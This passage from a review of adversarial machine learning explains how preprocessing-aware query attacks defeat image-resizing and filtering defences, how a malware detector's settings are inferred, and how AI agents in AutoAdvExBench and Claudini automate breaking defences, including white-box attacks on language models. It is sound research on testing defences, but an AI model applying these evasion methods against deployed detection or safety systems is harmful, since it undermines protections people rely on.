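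| Preprocessing | Attacker | Boundary | Sign-OPT | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.6 | 5.7 | 3.6 |
| Crop, 256 to 224 | Unaware | 5.3 | 6.5 | 4.2 |
| Crop, 256 to 224 | Aware | 4.6 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| Resize, 1,024 to 224 | Unaware | 21.2 | 24.8 | 16.5 |

The resizing method in the last row keeps about one pixel in 21 and discards the rest. By the same arithmetic, the ℓ2 distance should increase by a factor of 1,024/224 = 4.6, which is close to the measured increase for all three attacks. However, the larger picture has 21 times as many pixels to spread the change over. For HopSkipJump, the typical change to a colour value is about 2.4 brightness levels in both the first row and the last, so the unaware attacker's picture looks no noisier, and the ℓ2 distance exaggerates the protection in this case.

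An attacker who knows the preprocessing can avoid the waste. Sitawarin and colleagues shrink the picture themselves and query the system with pictures that are already the right size, which the system then passes to the network unchanged. Any existing query attack works on these small pictures. Once it has found an adversarial small picture u′, the attacker looks for the full-size picture closest to the original x that shrinks to exactly u′. Resizing is linear, so t(x) = Mx, and the answer is

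x′ = x + M⁺( u′ − Mx )

M⁺, the pseudo-inverse of M, gives the smallest change that has the required effect. When resizing keeps one pixel in 21, M⁺ changes only the pixels that are kept.

This shortcut works only if applying the preprocessing twice has the same effect as applying it once and the output can vary continuously. Rounding fails the second condition. For rounding and JPEG compression, Sitawarin and colleagues instead preprocess each trial picture before sending it, so that every query tests a change the system won't erase. They then pass the estimated gradient back through a differentiable version of the preprocessing. A transform redrawn for every query fails the first condition, so attackers still need averaging there.

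The attacker still has to identify the preprocessing. Sitawarin and colleagues also designed an attack that does this for common preprocessors, often in a few hundred queries, and it needs to be run only once per system. They found that even the least efficient attack that took account of the preprocessing beat every attack that ignored it. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, also from 2022, found that most defences designed to make resizing safe failed against a query attack that took account of the resizing, the defence and the classifier together.

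The approach also works outside vision. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), an attacker first works out which data-processing settings a malware detector uses, then trains substitute models with those settings. Using many substitutes at once raised the success rate above 90%. Keeping an ordinary resize method secret therefore gives little protection, because system builders choose from a short list of standard methods and a few hundred queries can reveal which one they chose.

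### Filters tested on attackers who ignore them

Two studies from 2026 measured the same quantity, the share of an attack's damage that a filter repairs:

recovery = (score with filter − score under attack) / (score without attack − score under attack)

Zero means that the filter made no difference, and one means that it undid the attack completely.

*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-Based Thyroid Nodule Segmentation in Ultrasound* (Dietrich and McShannon, 2026) reports attacks on a network that outlines lumps in the thyroid. The network was scored by the Dice coefficient, which is 1 when its outline matches a radiologist's and 0 when the two don't overlap. One attack, which added speckle-like noise near the edge of the lump, reduced the average score on 31 test images from 0.76 to 0.47. Three defences based on blurring, rescaling or averaging over random copies recovered 28% to 36%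 of the loss. None gave a statistically significant improvement against a second attack, which altered the image's mid-range frequencies.

Dietrich and McShannon created the adversarial images once, against the undefended network, and then passed them through each defence. They call this realistic because a hospital might add a filter without the attacker's knowledge. But their attacker could also query the network up to 500 times per clip. If a filter were already installed, those queries would pass through it, and the attack would adapt to it even if the attacker didn't know it was there. The recovery figures therefore apply mainly to images made before the filter was installed, and even for those images the filters left most of the damage.

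Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARB4WM*, tested filters as a defense against attacks on the camera images of agents that control simulated robots and other moving objects. The agents use world models, which are networks that learn to predict how an agent's surroundings will change. JPEG compression and median filtering recovered the most performance when the attacker ignored the filter. Recovery fell when the attacker differentiated through the filter or approximated its gradient, and it fell more for these two filters than for random noise.

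Adaptive attacks reduced recovery less for noise because noise had recovered little to begin with and sometimes made the agent perform worse. The smaller drop therefore doesn't mean that noise was the better defence. Among the tasks, filtering helped most when a robot had to slide a plate, probably because the plate and table are still recognisable in a blurred picture. It helped least with balancing a thin pole, which blurring can obscure. The iterative attacks used only ten steps, so a longer adaptive attack might reduce recovery further.

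### How much skill an adaptive attack takes

Even a weak transform may be useful if few people know how to get around it. Breaking the 2018 defences took experienced researchers, and the rebuilt BaRT needed a specially designed attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could do this work by having them attack 75 defences for image classifiers. Of these, 51 are real research implementations, and 24 are published defences that a Google self-study course rewrote as clear, simple exercises.

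The agent can have the paper, the code and 1,000 images, and it has to return altered images that stay within a standard budget. An attack counts as successful if it cuts the defence's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on clean images. General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences, so Carlini and colleagues built one that works in four steps:

1. Run the defence as a single function that takes an image and returns label probabilities.
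2. Make that function differentiable, for example by finding a substitute for a preprocessing step that has no useful derivative.
3. Try the one-step fast gradient sign method, to check that the gradient points in a useful direction.
4. Extend this to an iterative attack such as PGD.

In the March 2025 version of the paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on real defences. It completed the first step for 31 of the 51 defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the fourth for 11, a success rate of 21%. Half of its 40 failures came before it had to compute any gradient, often because the defence altered images with complicated code that was hard to rewrite. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the models kept calling functions that the old version lacks. Complicated code and an outdated library have little to do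 with how robust a defence is.

The other failures were more like the problems human attackers had faced. The agent failed on nine defences because it couldn't make them differentiable, and on nine more because the gradient it obtained was useless. In one case it wrapped the whole non-differentiable part in a function whose made-up gradient was the sum of the input pixels. When a defence had obfuscated gradients, the agent never found the correct fix. Giving it the paper didn't help, and supplying a published attack on the defence didn't significantly improve its success rate.

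The conference version (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, July 2025) reported better results, with the strongest ensemble of agents breaking 87% of the exercises and 37% of the real defences. Claude Opus 4 on its own broke 79% and 30%, while the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% and 13%. Opus 4's gains were mainly on the real defences, so most of the improvement was in dealing with untidy research code. In the March version, attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model.

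These scores are well over a year old, so they are weak evidence of what the models of late 2026 can do. The project's public results table, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists nothing newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and nobody seems to have published scores for later models. More recent evidence comes from attacks on language models. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents working without human help devised new white-box attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones. The agents did much worse without a library of earlier attacks to build on. Athalye and colleagues published the code for their 2018 attacks, so an agent attacking image defences would have a similar starting point.
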